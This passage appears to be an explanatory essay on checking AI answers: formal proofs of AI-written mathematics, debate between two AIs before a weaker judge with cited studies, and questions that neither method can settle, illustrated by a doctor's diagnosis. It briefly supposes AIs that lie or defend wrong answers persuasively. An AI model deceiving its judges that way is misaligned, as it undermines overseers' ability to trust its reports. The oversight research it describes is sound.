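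In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by a model it hadn't made public, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. The same model wrote all the manuscripts, but readers have much stronger grounds for believing the results with formal proofs. Those proofs are some evidence that the other results are correct too, though perhaps not much. A false result can't have a valid formal proof, so any errors are most likely to be in the manuscripts without one.

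The doctor can use the method for small parts of her problem. A simple program can check the arithmetic of a dose or compare a prescription with a list of dangerous drug combinations. But she can't prove from axioms that this patient has the disease, because the record only makes it probable.

### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed another kind of check, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is as capable as the liar. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in an argument once the other AI has pointed it out.

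In the hospital, one AI might argue that the patient's blood results have risen steadily over three visits, and the other might reply that the third result came from a different laboratory that uses different units. The doctor couldn't have found this in ten minutes, but she can check it in one because she only has to look at a single line of the record.

Debate can also make an AI's persuasiveness better evidence that it is right. An AI that argues alone may be almost as convincing when it is wrong, while one that faces an equally skilled opponent has to answer the best available objections. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. The judges, who included people and weaker models, were right more often after a debate than after hearing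 one AI argue for an answer. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also found that debate was better than a single adviser. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on other tasks were mixed. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so they are limited evidence about debates between much more capable systems. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot, in which case neither will expose the other's mistake.

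In these experiments the debaters knew everything the judge knew, but the doctor has seen a sign that neither AI has been shown. If she keeps it to herself, even a perfect debate will only establish what the record supports. She should tell both AIs about it at the start and let them argue about how common it is with and without the disease. Debate may also draw out evidence she hadn't thought relevant. If one AI argues that the case depends on whether the patient has lost weight, and the patient has just mentioned that her clothes have become loose, the doctor can settle the dispute.

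### Questions that allow neither check

A proof requires a question that people can state exactly and settle by deduction, and debate requires a dispute that comes down to claims the judge can assess. Many questions meet neither condition. Two AIs might agree on every fact about a country's politics and still disagree about whether its government will fall, because they weigh many small considerations differently and no single one is decisive. A judge could check each fact without learning which overall judgement is better. A judge would have the same difficulty with a nurse who thinks a patient looks ill but can't say why.

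For both of these, the answer will eventually be known, so people can rely on a record of similar judgements. They can't do this for moral questions or long-term strategy. If two AIs debate whether an extra life barely worth living makes the world better, each can offer an argument that the judge finds compelling, and neither can point to a line in a record that shows the other is wrong. The judge may choose the side that argued better, even though the arguments are weak evidence because either side can be argued well.
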